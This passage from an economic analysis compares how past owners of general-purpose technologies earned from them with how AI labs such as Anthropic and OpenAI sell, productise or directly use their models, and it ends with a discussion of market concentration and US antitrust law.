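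Genentech became one of the most valuable companies in its field, and the Swiss drug company Roche paid $2.1 billion for a majority stake in 1990. Hundreds of other firms had the same licence to use gene splicing, so Genentech's success did not depend on exclusive access to it. Genentech had patents on particular products, good scientists and an early start. This differs from the direct-use view, in which a lab would profit by withholding the general technology.

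### Search: giving up licensing for advertising

Larry Page and Sergey Brin developed a better way of ranking web pages as students at Stanford in the 1990s. They couldn't interest established search companies in it, so they founded Google in 1998. In its early years, Google earned money by running searches for other websites. Its biggest customer was Yahoo, then far better known, which began using Google's results in 2000.

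Google started its own self-service advertising system the same year and soon moved to auctions in which advertisers paid for each click. According to its accounts, licensing and other services fell from a little under a quarter of its revenue in 2001 to about 3% in 2003, although licensing income grew.

When Google licensed its search engine to Yahoo, it had no way of knowing what a search for "mortgage" was worth compared with a search for a poem, and a flat fee couldn't reflect the difference. Google solved this problem by entering one business, advertising, and auctioning ads, so that advertisers' bids revealed what each search was worth to them. AI labs complain that they don't know what their tokens are worth either.

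Google could enter that business quickly because it needed few complementary assets. Users could reach its website as easily as Yahoo's, and small advertisers could sign up with a credit card. Licensing its search results to Yahoo had also helped, because Yahoo's visitors could see that the results came from Google. Yahoo was therefore paying for a service that promoted a competitor, and it replaced Google with its own search engine in 2004.

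Stanford owned the patent on Google's ranking method and took part of its payment in Google shares. It sold the shares for $336 million, more than the two universities together earned from their 468 gene-splicing licences. Very few university inventions, however, lead to a company as successful as Google.

### Cloud computing: selling the same service to rivals

Amazon ran many computers for its online shop, and in 2006 it began selling similar computing and storage to outsiders. A virtual server cost 10 cents an hour, whatever the customer did with it. Netflix, which competes with Amazon's video service, became one of its best-known customers.

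Amazon lost little by supplying Netflix, a rival. Netflix could have rented or bought servers elsewhere, and its use of Amazon's machines didn't make them less useful for selling books. In 2024 the cloud division produced about 17% of Amazon's sales and 58% of its operating profit, so the company now makes more profit from selling infrastructure to others than from its own shops.

Narayanan and Kapur looked at six industries that needed huge investments, including railways, electricity, telecoms and airlines, and found that the firms that built the capacity seldom kept much of the value. When telecom companies laid far too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, prices crashed and investors lost roughly $2 trillion. Cloud companies are an exception because they made it expensive for customers to leave. They charge for moving data out, offer discounts for committing to future spending and sell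 specialised services that don't exist in the same form elsewhere.

### Why inventors collect so little

Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg explained in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth"?* (1995) that a general-purpose technology creates most of its value only when the industries that use it make inventions of their own. For example, a better engine makes it worthwhile to dig a deeper mine, which in turn makes a better engine more valuable. The technology's makers and users both have to invest, but neither group receives the whole return.

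A larger share of the gain gives the supplier more reason to improve the technology but gives its customers less reason to invest in using it well. Under ordinary prices, each gets only part of the gain, so both invest too little.

A simplified example shows how this limits the supplier's income. A company that spends e million dollars adapting its business to an AI system gains 20√e million dollars from it. The lab sets what percentage of the gain it will take, and the company then chooses how much to spend.

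| Lab's share of the gain | Company spends on adapting | Gain | Lab receives | Company keeps after its spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $200 million | $0 | $100 million |
| 25% | $56 million | $150 million | $37.5 million | $56 million |
| 50% | $25 million | $100 million | $50 million | $25 million |
| 75% | $6 million | $50 million | $37.5 million | $6 million |

As a licensor, the lab earns the most by taking a 50% share, which brings in $50 million. If it took more, it would earn less, because the company would stop making the changes that create the gain. The lab would get the full $100 million if it ran the business itself and could adapt it just as well.

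The more the gain depends on the customer's own spending, the smaller the lab's most profitable share. If the gain is proportional to eᵃ, where e is that spending and a is between 0 and 1, the most profitable share is 1 − a. The table assumes that a is 0.5. The share would be 90% if a were 0.1, but only 20% if a were 0.8, as it might be for a technology that is useless until the customer rebuilds its factory.

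A flat fee set in advance would avoid some of this, since the customer would keep every extra dollar its changes produced. But few customers would agree to a flat fee before they knew what the system was worth to them.

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg also describe how customers benefit one another. When one industry buys more of the technology, its supplier has more reason to improve it, and the other industries that use it gain. American military and space programmes paid high prices for early semiconductors, and computer makers later bought better ones for much less. Neither the semiconductor suppliers nor their early customers could charge everyone who benefited from the improvements.

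All of this fits Nordhaus's estimate that American innovators kept about 2.2% of the gains from their inventions, though the estimate covers all innovations, not just general-purpose technologies.

### How the cases compare

| Technology | How the owner earned money | How long control lasted | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | A third of coal savings, plus some mine shares | Patent, 1769 to 1800 | The partners, copper buyers and some mines |
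| Electric light | Shares and cash for licences, plus equipment sales | Lamp patent, 1880 to 1894, disputed until 1892 | Equipment makers, then factories and households |
| Telephone | Rent, then stakes in local companies | Patents to 1894, the network until the 1980s | AT&T's shareholders and telephone users |
| Transistor | Royalties of 5%, later 2%, then nothing | About 6 years | New chip and computer companies |
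| Gene splicing | Small fees and royalties; Genentech also sold drugs | Patent, 1980 to 1997 | Drug companies and patients |
| Search | Licence fees, then its own advertising | No monopoly on search, but a lead of over 20 years | Google, advertisers and users |
| Cloud computing | A charge for each hour of use | No exclusive technology | Amazon and the firms that rent from it |

No owner in the table ran businesses across most of the industries that used its technology. The owners that did best from direct use, AT&T and Google, each concentrated on one industry where they could get the customers and equipment they needed. Most of the others used an arrangement between a plain fee and full ownership, such as a percentage of savings, a royalty on sales or shares in the customer.

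These arrangements also changed as the owner learned more or grew richer. Bell's company, Google and Genentech all moved from licensing towards direct use, while Amazon moved the other way. A lab might reasonably license first, because the revenue would help pay for a later attempt at direct use and its customers may show it which business is worth entering.

### Does the comparison hold for human-level AI?

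Watt knew much less about copper mining than about engines, and Stanford's patent office could not have designed an insulin factory. Both needed customers partly because the customers had skills they lacked, and neither could have hired enough skilled people for every industry. Human-level AI would give a lab those skills.

In the simplified model, that would lower *a*. The system could rewrite the customer's software, redesign its procedures and train its staff, so much less of the gain would depend on the customer's own effort. If *a* fell from 0.5 to 0.1, a lab with no rival could raise its share from half to nine-tenths without discouraging its customer much. This is the best reason to think that AI might break the historical pattern, but it improves licensing as well as direct use, and a lab that can take 90% by licensing has less to gain from replacing its customers.

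AI could also make complicated licences easier to run. In 1782 Watt doubted that supplying small mills was worthwhile, because a typical one would pay about £20 a year, little more than enough to cover the trouble. A lab could have its system negotiate thousands of small contracts and check the accounts behind each one. Customers would still have to trust the system, and Boulton's experience suggests that a very sophisticated calculation does not reassure customers when it comes from the company billing them.

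The earlier customers supplied more than skill. The Cornish investors had rights to the ore, Eli Lilly had factories and a track record with regulators, and the local electric companies had permission to run wires through their towns. Human-level AI wouldn't give a lab any of these, so even if *a* fell nearly to zero, the lab might have to leave a good part of the gain to whoever had them.

The largest difference may be that labs have much less time to profit from a lead. Watt had a legal monopoly for 31 years, and Bell's company and Stanford had about 17 each. A leading lab is usually ahead of another top lab by weeks or a few months. Electric motors took about 40 years after Edison's first New York power station to supply half of the power in American factories. Even if human-level AI made such a change happen twenty times as fast, in two years, most of the gain would arrive after a six-month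 lead had ended.

The historical evidence is also biased toward technologies that spread. A technology is classed as general-purpose because many industries used it, so one that its owner kept secret and used privately would probably be missing from the list. Renaissance's trading system is a rare private success that outsiders know something about. The seven cases therefore show how owners sold technologies that spread, but not how often secrecy would have been more profitable.

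Governments also shaped the outcomes. Narayanan and Kapur report that their colleague Mihir Kshirsagar attributes the thin profits of railways, electric companies and telecoms to regulation rather than anything inherent in the business. The transistor fits that explanation, since AT&T might have charged much more if it hadn't been facing a lawsuit. If Kshirsagar is right, the small share of the gains that past owners kept is a better guide to what governments would let a lab keep than to what it could keep without regulation.

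## What AI companies have done so far

OpenAI and Anthropic still earn most of their money by selling access to their models, through an API or their own products. Both have also entered markets their customers already served and set up ventures to rebuild other companies' work around AI. Direct use is rarer, though Anthropic has begun some drug research of its own, and Alphabet, Google's parent company, owns a business that designs drugs with its own models.

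### Revenue from access and from products

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023, its first year of commercial sales, to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, as Rijo reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026). In the first nine months of 2026, it took in $33.2 billion. Usage fees brought in $26.3 billion of that (79%) and subscriptions $6.9 billion (21%), according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile that draws on the company's amended prospectus. Together, fees and subscriptions make up the whole total, so Anthropic had no sizeable revenue from using its own models to run other businesses, such as drugs or trading.

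Usage fees include more than API sales. A company on Anthropic's Enterprise plan pays for each seat, plus API rates for its staff's use of Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. So some of the 79% presumably comes from Anthropic's own products.

Claude Code supplied roughly an eighth of Anthropic's sales in the first quarter of 2026. Its annual run rate passed $2.5 billion in February, according to Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, and Anthropic's total sales for the quarter were $4.7 billion, or about $19 billion a year. Claude Code's share has probably changed since, because customers are moving beyond the API to Claude Code and Cowork, as Lorica notes in *Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

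A run rate is a yearly figure projected from recent sales, so one good month can raise it a lot. According to a Reuters columnist quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage sales by 13, multiplying a month of subscriptions by 12, and adding the two.

OpenAI told investors that its revenue rose by nearly 50% in the third quarter, to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Business customers and consumers each supplied about half, and business sales had doubled since the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg and *The Wall Street Journal*. If both reports are right, businesses accounted for about $2.5 billion of the $3.3 billion increase. Businesses buy both API access and products such as ChatGPT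 Work and the coding agent Codex, so these figures don't show how much revenue came from each.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | $6.7 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Operating loss, third quarter | $0.6 billion | $10.9 billion |
| Known split of revenue | 79% usage fees, 21% subscriptions | About half businesses, half consumers |
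| Sales through cloud partners | Counts the full sale | Counts only its own share in some channels |
| Advertising | None | Began testing it in ChatGPT's cheaper tiers |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue figures aren't quite comparable, because the two companies count sales through cloud partners differently. Marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, according to Lorica. If the cloud companies kept a fifth of each sale, for example, subtracting their share would lower Anthropic's revenue by about 10%, which would still leave it well ahead of OpenAI.

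Lorica reports that models Anthropic released in the six months before September brought in more than 80% of its third-quarter revenue, or over $13.5 billion. A lab that kept each new model to itself for six months would lose some, but not all, of this revenue. Some customers would switch to a rival, and the lab would have to cut the price of its older model to keep the rest.

### Entering customers' markets

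Claude Code was Anthropic's first big move into a market that its customers already served. Programmers had been using Claude through Cursor, a coding app built largely on Anthropic's models. In February 2025 Anthropic launched Claude Code, its own coding agent, and began competing with one of its best customers. By early 2026, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together held more than 70% of the market for AI coding tools, in roughly equal shares, according to figures from the research firm CB Insights cited in Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026).

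Anthropic tried the same approach in law and finance in February 2026, when it released add-ons for Cowork that automate routine document work. Shares in Thomson Reuters and RELX, which sell specialised information and software to those professions, fell sharply. Brookings thought investors had probably overreacted, because most law firms and banks would still want an outside supplier to check software they depend on.

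A lab earns more per user by selling a finished product than by selling the model inside it, but doing so may drive away the firms that buy the model. Suppose a coding app has 100 users who each pay $100 a month, and its maker passes $60 of that to the lab. The lab receives $6,000 a month. It then launches its own app at the same price. If the app maker keeps buying from the lab, the lab gains $40 a month for every user who moves to its app. If the app maker switches to another lab's model, the first lab loses $60 a month for every user who stays with the app maker, and it has to win 60 of the 100 users to get back to $6,000.

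Some of Anthropic's customers have reacted this way. Spellbook, which sells software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic released Claude for Legal, according to a Forbes report that Sacra cites. Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or $1.7 billion each on average, so offending one of them would be expensive.

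OpenAI and Google have also moved into business software. OpenAI updated Codex in February 2026 and soon after released Frontier, a platform on which companies build and supervise agents. Google sells coding tools and business applications under the Gemini name. A company that switches labs to avoid buying from a competitor may therefore end up buying from another competitor.

Mihir Kshirsagar, a lawyer at Princeton, expects thin margins on model access to push labs into applications. Prices already show signs of pressure. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) lists "aggressive price cuts" among the reasons for OpenAI's recovery. Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

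Customers can also leave easily. Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment, as Franzen explains in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (2026), while the company has to pay for some of its computing power for years whether it uses it or not. Products that people use habitually might make the income steadier.

These products are still far from capturing most of the value of knowledge work, which Anthropic puts at more than $40 trillion a year. Enterprise users who don't write code spend under $75 a month on average (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). That is less than $900 a year, or under 2% of a $50,000 salary.

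### Cutting customers off

Anthropic has refused access to Claude in at least three cases:

| Date | Who lost access | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Windsurf, a coding start-up | OpenAI was close to buying it |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | It had used Claude to test GPT-5 before launch |
| January 2026 | xAI, Elon Musk's AI company | It was using Claude through Cursor while developing its own model |

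In early June 2025, Anthropic, Windsurf's main supplier, cut most of the company's direct access to Claude. Brookings dates the case to April, but that was when news came out that OpenAI was in talks to buy Windsurf. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI." The takeover later fell through.

Brookings suspects Anthropic had a second motive, because it was building up Claude Code at the time and hoped to sell it to the same programmers. That is possible, but Anthropic kept supplying Cursor, a much larger competitor of Claude Code. In all three cases, the access would have helped another lab or a company that another lab was about to own. The cases are good evidence that Anthropic will refuse to supply rival labs, but weaker evidence that it will cut off an ordinary software company for competing with one of its products.

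However, Anthropic's terms would allow it to do so. They forbid customers from using its services "to build a competing product or service." Read literally, this covers a coding app or a legal assistant as well as a rival model. The OpenAI and Google terms that Brookings quotes are narrower and only forbid customers from developing competing models.

A threat to cut off a customer is weaker when the customer can go elsewhere. Brookings notes that OpenAI and Google had coding models about as good as Anthropic's in early 2026, and that open-weight models from China were another option. But all the leading labs want the same business customers, so they might all refuse to supply app makers at the same time. American law does not always require a company to supply its competitors.

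Anthropic says customers on its platform get the same building blocks it uses for its own applications. As long as that is true and customers also get its newest models on the same day as its own apps, an app maker can compete with Anthropic on equal terms in everything except price. Anthropic pays only the computing cost of each token, while the app maker also pays Anthropic's margin.

### Engineers for hire

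OpenAI and Anthropic have both started offering services, sending people to help customers reorganise their work. In May 2026 OpenAI launched the OpenAI Deployment Company with several investment firms to place engineers inside large organisations. The same month, Anthropic announced a similar company, aimed mainly at mid-sized businesses, with the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs.

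Factories got the full benefit of electric motors only after their owners rearranged the buildings, and AI seems to require similar changes in how companies work. The accounting and consulting firm PwC reportedly used Claude to cut one insurance underwriting process from ten weeks to ten days. Somebody had to work out which steps to drop, connect Claude to the insurer's records and decide who would check the results. If most customers can't do that themselves, a lab that helps them will sell more tokens.

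The engineers' fees are unlikely to be the main attraction for labs. An engineer who bills $2,000 a day for 220 days brings in $440,000 a year, while Anthropic's yearly revenue per employee is more than $6.6 million. A separate company with outside investors lets a lab expand this work without adding many consultants to its own staff. The investment firms also own stakes in hundreds of businesses that are likely customers for the ventures.

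These ventures are still a form of licensing, because the customer keeps its business and its profits. But the engineers learn how an insurer or a hospital works, and the lab could use that general experience if it wanted to run such a business, even if its contracts keep the customer's data private.

Labs still leave much of this work to other firms. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, PwC builds it into projects for clients, and Anthropic has committed $100 million to training and supporting such partners. The labs' own ventures will compete with some of these firms, as Claude Code competes with Cursor.

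### A share of what customers discover

OpenAI has talked about taking part of the profit from what customers discover with its models. Friar wrote in January 2026 that licensing, agreements over intellectual property and charges for results "will share in the value created" in fields such as drug discovery and energy. She also gave the example of a drug company that makes a breakthrough with OpenAI's technology and pays OpenAI a percentage of the drug's sales. Sam Altman has also raised the idea of sharing in customers' discoveries. Friar described this as a future source of income, on top of OpenAI's existing subscriptions, usage fees and advertising.

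If a company spends $100,000 on an AI lab's tokens and uses them to find a drug that sells for $1 billion a year, the lab gets $100,000. With a 1% royalty, it would get $10 million a year.

However, according to figures from Vas Narasimhan of Novartis, a new drug candidate has only an 8% chance of approval, and approval takes about twelve years. If an approved drug then brings in $1 billion a year in sales for ten years, and investors want a 10% annual return, a 1% royalty on one candidate is worth about $1.6 million today. The lab would need royalties on more than 10,000 such candidates to match what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026.

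Competition between labs makes even $1.6 million hard to collect. A drug company could take the same problem to another lab that charges only for tokens, or run an open-weight model on its own computers. It could also dispute how much the model contributed. Even if the model proposed the molecule, chemists may have rejected earlier candidates, a contract laboratory may have run the tests, and another company's model may have predicted the side effects. The drug company pays for the trials, so it has little reason to share sales revenue with one of many suppliers.

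A lab would have a better claim to a royalty if it contributed something the customer couldn't easily get elsewhere. For example, it might pay for a very large search itself and own the resulting patents. It would then be close to a biotechnology company, like Genentech when it licensed insulin to Eli Lilly.

### Drug research by the labs themselves

Anthropic has taken a small step in that direction. When it launched Claude Science, a product for researchers, it announced that it would start its own drug programmes. The Decoder reports that these will address neglected diseases, which drug companies avoid because they expect no profit. Anthropic didn't name any specific diseases. The work is at the preclinical stage, before any tests in people, so an approved drug is probably many years away.

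Anthropic said it is running the programmes because they fit its public mission and because doing the research itself should teach it how to build better tools for the drug industry. It did not give profit from the drugs as a reason. Choosing diseases that the industry ignores also lets Anthropic avoid competing with the drug companies it hopes will buy Claude Science. It is using its system directly in a part of the market where direct use is least likely to be profitable, and the knowledge it gains will help it sell access.

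Anthropic has also bought companies. In December 2025 it acquired Bun, which makes tools for running JavaScript programs, and used it to improve Claude Code. In April 2026 it reportedly bought Coefficient Bio, a small start-up that applied AI to drug research, for about $400 million in shares. Anthropic gained scientists who know the field, but no factories or drugs on the market. Both purchases are tiny compared with what a large drug company would cost.

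Research by AI agents can be very cheap. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched biological datasets for 21 hours and helped identify a system of enzymes whose function is still unknown. The agents used 210 million tokens. Even at $50 per million, the highest price on Sacra's list of current Claude models, that would have cost an outside customer $10,500. Finding out what the enzymes do and whether they are useful will take laboratory work that costs far more.

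Isomorphic Labs is a clearer case of direct use. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, founded it within Alphabet in 2021 to design drugs with AI. It builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. When DeepMind and Isomorphic announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, they let scientists use it for free through a website but barred commercial use. Isomorphic, however, could use the full system to look for drugs.

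But Isomorphic also works with other drug companies. In January 2024 it agreed to search for drugs for Eli Lilly and Novartis, which together paid $82.5 million upfront and promised nearly $3 billion more if the work reached certain goals. The partners get molecules rather than access to the models. They also take on the trials, so Isomorphic can earn something long before any drug of its own is on sale. It is developing some drugs for itself too. Hassabis had expected the first clinical trials in 2025, but by early 2026 the company was aiming for the end of 2026.

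This arrangement suits a specialised system. Isomorphic's models are useful mainly for designing drugs, so Alphabet gives up few other customers by keeping them private. A lab that kept a general model private to benefit its drug business would also give up customers such as programmers and accountants.

### Rumours of secret trading

There are rumours that a leading lab already trades on financial markets with its own model, but no leading lab has announced such a business. Trading profits wouldn't necessarily count as revenue, so Anthropic could have made some without changing the split between usage fees and subscriptions. However, Anthropic is preparing to sell shares and has to tell investors about any activity large enough to matter to them, so it is unlikely to have a big undisclosed trading operation. OpenAI is still private and discloses much less.

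The best-known link between AI and trading is DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng started in 2023 with money and chips from High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund he founded. DeepSeek published its models for anyone to download. If Liang had thought a leading language model was worth more as a secret trading tool, High-Flyer would have been well placed to use it. But DeepSeek has seldom had the world's best model, so it had less of an advantage to protect.

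### Restricting the strongest models

Labs have held back strong models for safety reasons. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to put Claude Mythos Preview on general sale because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software weaknesses. Anthropic instead gave access to a group of technology companies and other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools.

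Anthropic later turned this into a regular arrangement. According to Sacra, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, while Mythos is for approved users working on cybersecurity or the life sciences. Most customers therefore get nearly all of the model's general ability, and a few get help with work that would be dangerous if misused.

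This is still licensing, but with fewer customers for the riskiest abilities. A bank that can use Mythos to find holes in its software gets something that a smaller competitor may not, so the choice of customers has commercial effects even if Anthropic makes it on safety grounds. The safety reason is also convenient for a lab that is short of chips, since serving fewer customers takes less computing power. But Anthropic sold the same underlying model to the public as Fable, which it probably would not have done if its main aim had been to keep the model's commercial value for itself.

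Employees at both companies have discussed keeping stronger models for internal use only. A lab that did this permanently would need another way to earn money from those models.

### How far this conduct supports each view

Labs have moved towards products much faster than towards direct use. Alex Kantrowitz advises a lab with a narrow lead to build products and stop selling its models. Anthropic and OpenAI have built products but still sell their models.

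Their costs help to explain why. Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion under its computing contracts and other commitments in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than it would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Its cash, investments and unused credit came to $146.6 billion, enough to cover those payments for about two years without any revenue, if it had no other costs. But the payments will grow. The company expects to incur about $447.5 billion before 2031, an average of roughly $105 billion a year. A drug programme couldn't bring in money fast enough to replace what Anthropic's customers pay, and a trading business would have to be larger than any that exists.

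OpenAI's past sales give a rough estimate of the revenue a lab would lose by diverting computing power to its own businesses. Friar wrote that OpenAI's annualised revenue grew from $2 billion in 2023 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while its computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $10 billion per gigawatt in both years. If OpenAI had used a tenth of its 2025 capacity for its own businesses, they would have needed to bring in about $2 billion a year to match that average. The lost revenue would be lower if a lab had spare chips and higher if it had to turn away its best customers.

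The labs' behaviour so far fits the licensing view best, but it is weak evidence about human-level AI. Claude Fable 5.2 completes about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, so a lab that replaced its customers today would still have to hire people to do much of their work. The labs may choose differently once AI can do that work. OpenAI and Anthropic have also both cut prices, and customers have moved between them, which gives some support to the competition view. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that people disliked and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra.

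The research view has support too, because Anthropic appears to use more of its computing power for training and experiments than for its customers.

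## Market concentration and whether labs should use their systems for profit

If a lab stopped selling its best system and used it to run its own businesses, it would compete with the firms it used to supply. That could leave a few labs in control of many industries, though in some cases it would also make products cheaper.

### How a lab could come to dominate many industries

In the earlier example, a lab whose system cuts the cost of a product from $60 to $40 charges just under $60 and takes the whole market. At first, the old firms and their workers lose.

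The price stays at $60 only because the old firms could return. That threat weakens as they sell their equipment and their staff find other work. Once none of them can return, the lab's most profitable price is $70. The lab then sells 30 units instead of 40 and makes a profit of $900 instead of $800, and buyers are $350 worse off in total than before the lab arrived.

A lab that sold access and later withdrew it could raise the price sooner, because after a few years with the system, a firm may have dismissed everyone who knew how to do the work without it. If losing access raises the firm's cost to $70 instead of back to $60, the lab can charge almost $70 while the firm is still in business.

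Because human-level AI would supply many of the skills that each industry needs, a lab could have the same cost advantage in industries as different as insurance and advertising. Competition authorities usually look at one market at a time and might miss the combined effect. A lab with 30% of sales in each of twenty industries would have no monopoly, but a company in a dispute with the lab would find it hard to avoid doing business with it.

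Vipra and Korinek gave an early account of this danger. They describe labs joining up with their suppliers, such as cloud companies, and moving into their customers' markets. Both make it harder for newcomers to compete, because they have to build several stages of the business at once. In one scenario, a model becomes so much cheaper than human web designers that knowledge of web design eventually survives only in the model. They saw an early sign of this in the falling traffic to Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions.

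A lab can also give some companies an advantage in a market where it owns no business. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, it gave early access to a few companies, including the payments firm Stripe, in which Sam Altman had invested. Vipra and Korinek want regulators to watch such arrangements as closely as mergers, and to consider treating the makers of leading models like public utilities, with rules on price, quality and equal access. They expected one or a few companies to dominate the market for the most advanced models. Only a few companies lead that market today, but none has stayed ahead of the others for long, which makes it harder for any of them to gain lasting control of other industries.

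### When a lab would give its rivals worse service

Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, models a lab that sells access to app makers and also sells an app of its own. The lab decides how good a service each app maker gets, including how fast the model responds and how much text it can read at once. Each app maker pays a fixed fee for access, and consumers choose between apps by quality and price. An app's quality depends partly on the lab's service and partly on its maker's own work:

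app quality = α × service + (1 − α) × maker's effort

Worse service for rivals sends some of their users to the lab's app, but it also drives some rivals away, and they stop paying for access. The lab gives rivals worse service than it gives itself when the first effect is larger:

α × m × L × [(1 − L) + s] > p × ρ × η / q

On the left, m is the lab's profit on each sale of its own app, L is that app's market share and s is each rival's share. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance that a rival buys access, q is the quality of service it gets, and η measures how strongly ρ responds to q.

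The lab therefore treats rivals worse when its own app is more profitable, and better when access fees are high or rivals can easily leave. In the model, fee income is the lab's only reason to treat rivals well. If the fee p were zero, the lab would lose nothing when rivals left, so it would give them the worst service it could. A lab that expected to earn nearly all its money from its own businesses would have little to lose from rivals leaving, even before it closed its API.

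Besanson also considers a lab that treats app makers well until they depend on it. Suppose an app maker earns $100,000 a month using the lab's model and could earn $90,000 using another lab's, but switching would cost it the equivalent of $30,000 a month. The lab can then degrade the service until the app maker earns only $60,000 a month, and the app maker would still gain nothing by switching.

A lab can instead reserve a better AI system for itself or a few partners. In the economic model, the lab's gain from doing so grows with the difference in ability and with the share of customers it shuts out. Pure direct use is the extreme case, in which the lab shuts out all customers.

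The directions of these effects are more convincing than Besanson's ratings of particular companies. Google has the highest rating, a gap of 0.27 between its own service and its rivals' on a scale from 0 to 1. But with the values Besanson lists for Google, the formula can't produce a gap above about 0.08, whatever the market shares. The model also includes only one lab, while real app makers can choose among several and use software that switches between them.

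Besanson suggests a direct test, sending identical requests through a lab's own app and its API for several months and comparing speed and errors. As of April 2026, Besanson knew of no public evidence that Anthropic gave Claude Code better service than competing tools.

### When users gain from a merger

An app maker and a lab may also serve users better as one company. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) study this in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, using a two-period economic model. One lab sells an AI model in the first period, and another lab offers an equally capable one in the second. An app maker spends money adapting a model for its users. The more they use the app, the cheaper it becomes to adapt the same lab's model again.

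If the first lab and the app maker merge, the app maker no longer pays a fee for each use, so it invests more in its product. But the merged company has to use its own model in both periods, even if the second lab's model would be cheaper to adapt by the second period.

The result depends on k, the strength of learning from experience. The table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the values from one of their illustrations. The units are arbitrary, and total welfare includes the second lab's profit.

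| k | Joint profit, separate | Joint profit, merged | Users' benefit, separate | Users' benefit, merged | Total welfare, separate | Total welfare, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 43 | 31 | 104 | 39 | 154 | 70 |
| 0.10 | 43 | 41 | 104 | 71 | 154 | 112 |
| 0.15 | 43 | 46 | 104 | 93 | 154 | 139 |
| 0.18 | 43 | 49 | 104 | 108 | 154 | 157 |

When k is 0.15, the two companies gain from merging but their users lose, so a profitable takeover does not necessarily benefit the public. When k is 0.18, the companies and their users all gain, and only the second lab loses.

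This model has a single app maker, so it leaves out the harm a merger might do to competing apps. It also leaves out the price users pay and assumes that the two labs' AI models are equally capable. If the first lab's AI model were much better, the merged company would give up little by using it for everything, and a merger would look better than it does here. Xu and colleagues find that a merged company serves users better if it remains free to use the other lab's AI model for some of its work.

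### Where direct use would lower prices

In the earlier examples, buyers pay less under direct use than under licensing when a single firm controls the industry:

| Industry and system | Price before | Price if one lab charges a royalty | Price if the lab enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many firms, $40 system | $60 | $60 | Just under $60 |
| Many firms, $10 system | $60 | $55 | $55 |
| One firm, $40 system | $80 | $80 | Just under $60 |
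| One firm, $10 system | $80 | $77.50 | $55 |

With the $40 system, a monopolist that pays a $20 royalty has the same costs as before and keeps charging $80. A lab that enters the market has to charge less than $60 to keep the monopolist out, and buyers gain about $600. So a lab would do the public the most good by entering industries where customers already pay too much, provided that whatever protects the monopolist doesn't keep the lab out too.

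If two labs have the $40 system and compete on price, buyers pay $40 whether the labs use it directly or license it. Competition between labs therefore matters more to buyers than that choice does.

### When an American company may refuse to sell

American law allows a company to win a whole market through lower costs. A lab that charged $59 for something that cost it $40 would not be selling at a loss to ruin its rivals, so a claim of predatory pricing would probably fail.

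A company can usually also refuse to supply its rivals, even if it is a monopolist. The leading case is *Verizon v. Trinko*, a 2004 Supreme Court decision. Verizon had a duty under telecoms law to let rival phone companies use its network, and a customer of one rival sued, claiming that Verizon was deliberately handling rivals' orders badly. The Court ruled that the customer had no claim under antitrust law. It reasoned that forcing companies to share what they build would discourage them from building it, and would leave judges to set the price.

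The exceptions are narrow. In 1985 the Court ruled against a company that owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado. After years of selling a joint ticket with the owner of the fourth mountain, the company ended the arrangement and refused to sell lift tickets to its rival even at full price, which suggested it was giving up money to hurt a competitor. In 1973 the Court ruled against Otter Tail, an electricity company that carried power for some customers but refused to do so for towns that wanted to replace it as their local supplier. Some lower courts have also required monopolists to share an "essential facility", but the Supreme Court has never endorsed that idea.

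Under these cases, a lab that had never sold access to its human-level system would face little legal risk for refusing to sell it. The risk would be greater if the lab had sold access profitably for years and then cut off only its competitors, because its conduct would look more like the ski company's. A lab that plans to enter its customers' markets therefore has a legal reason not to sell them the system in the first place.

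The rules on monopolies may not apply to today's labs, because American courts rarely find that a company with less than half of a market has monopoly power. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a report for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, cites an estimate that Anthropic had 40% of business spending on model access in 2025, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Ramzanali and Rajan worry about "serial monopoly", in which one lab after another dominates for a few months, but a lawsuit would take far longer than that.

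Labs have much less freedom to act together than alone. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to stop selling access so that each could take over different industries, they would probably break the law against agreements that restrain trade, even if none of them had a monopoly.

### What European law reaches

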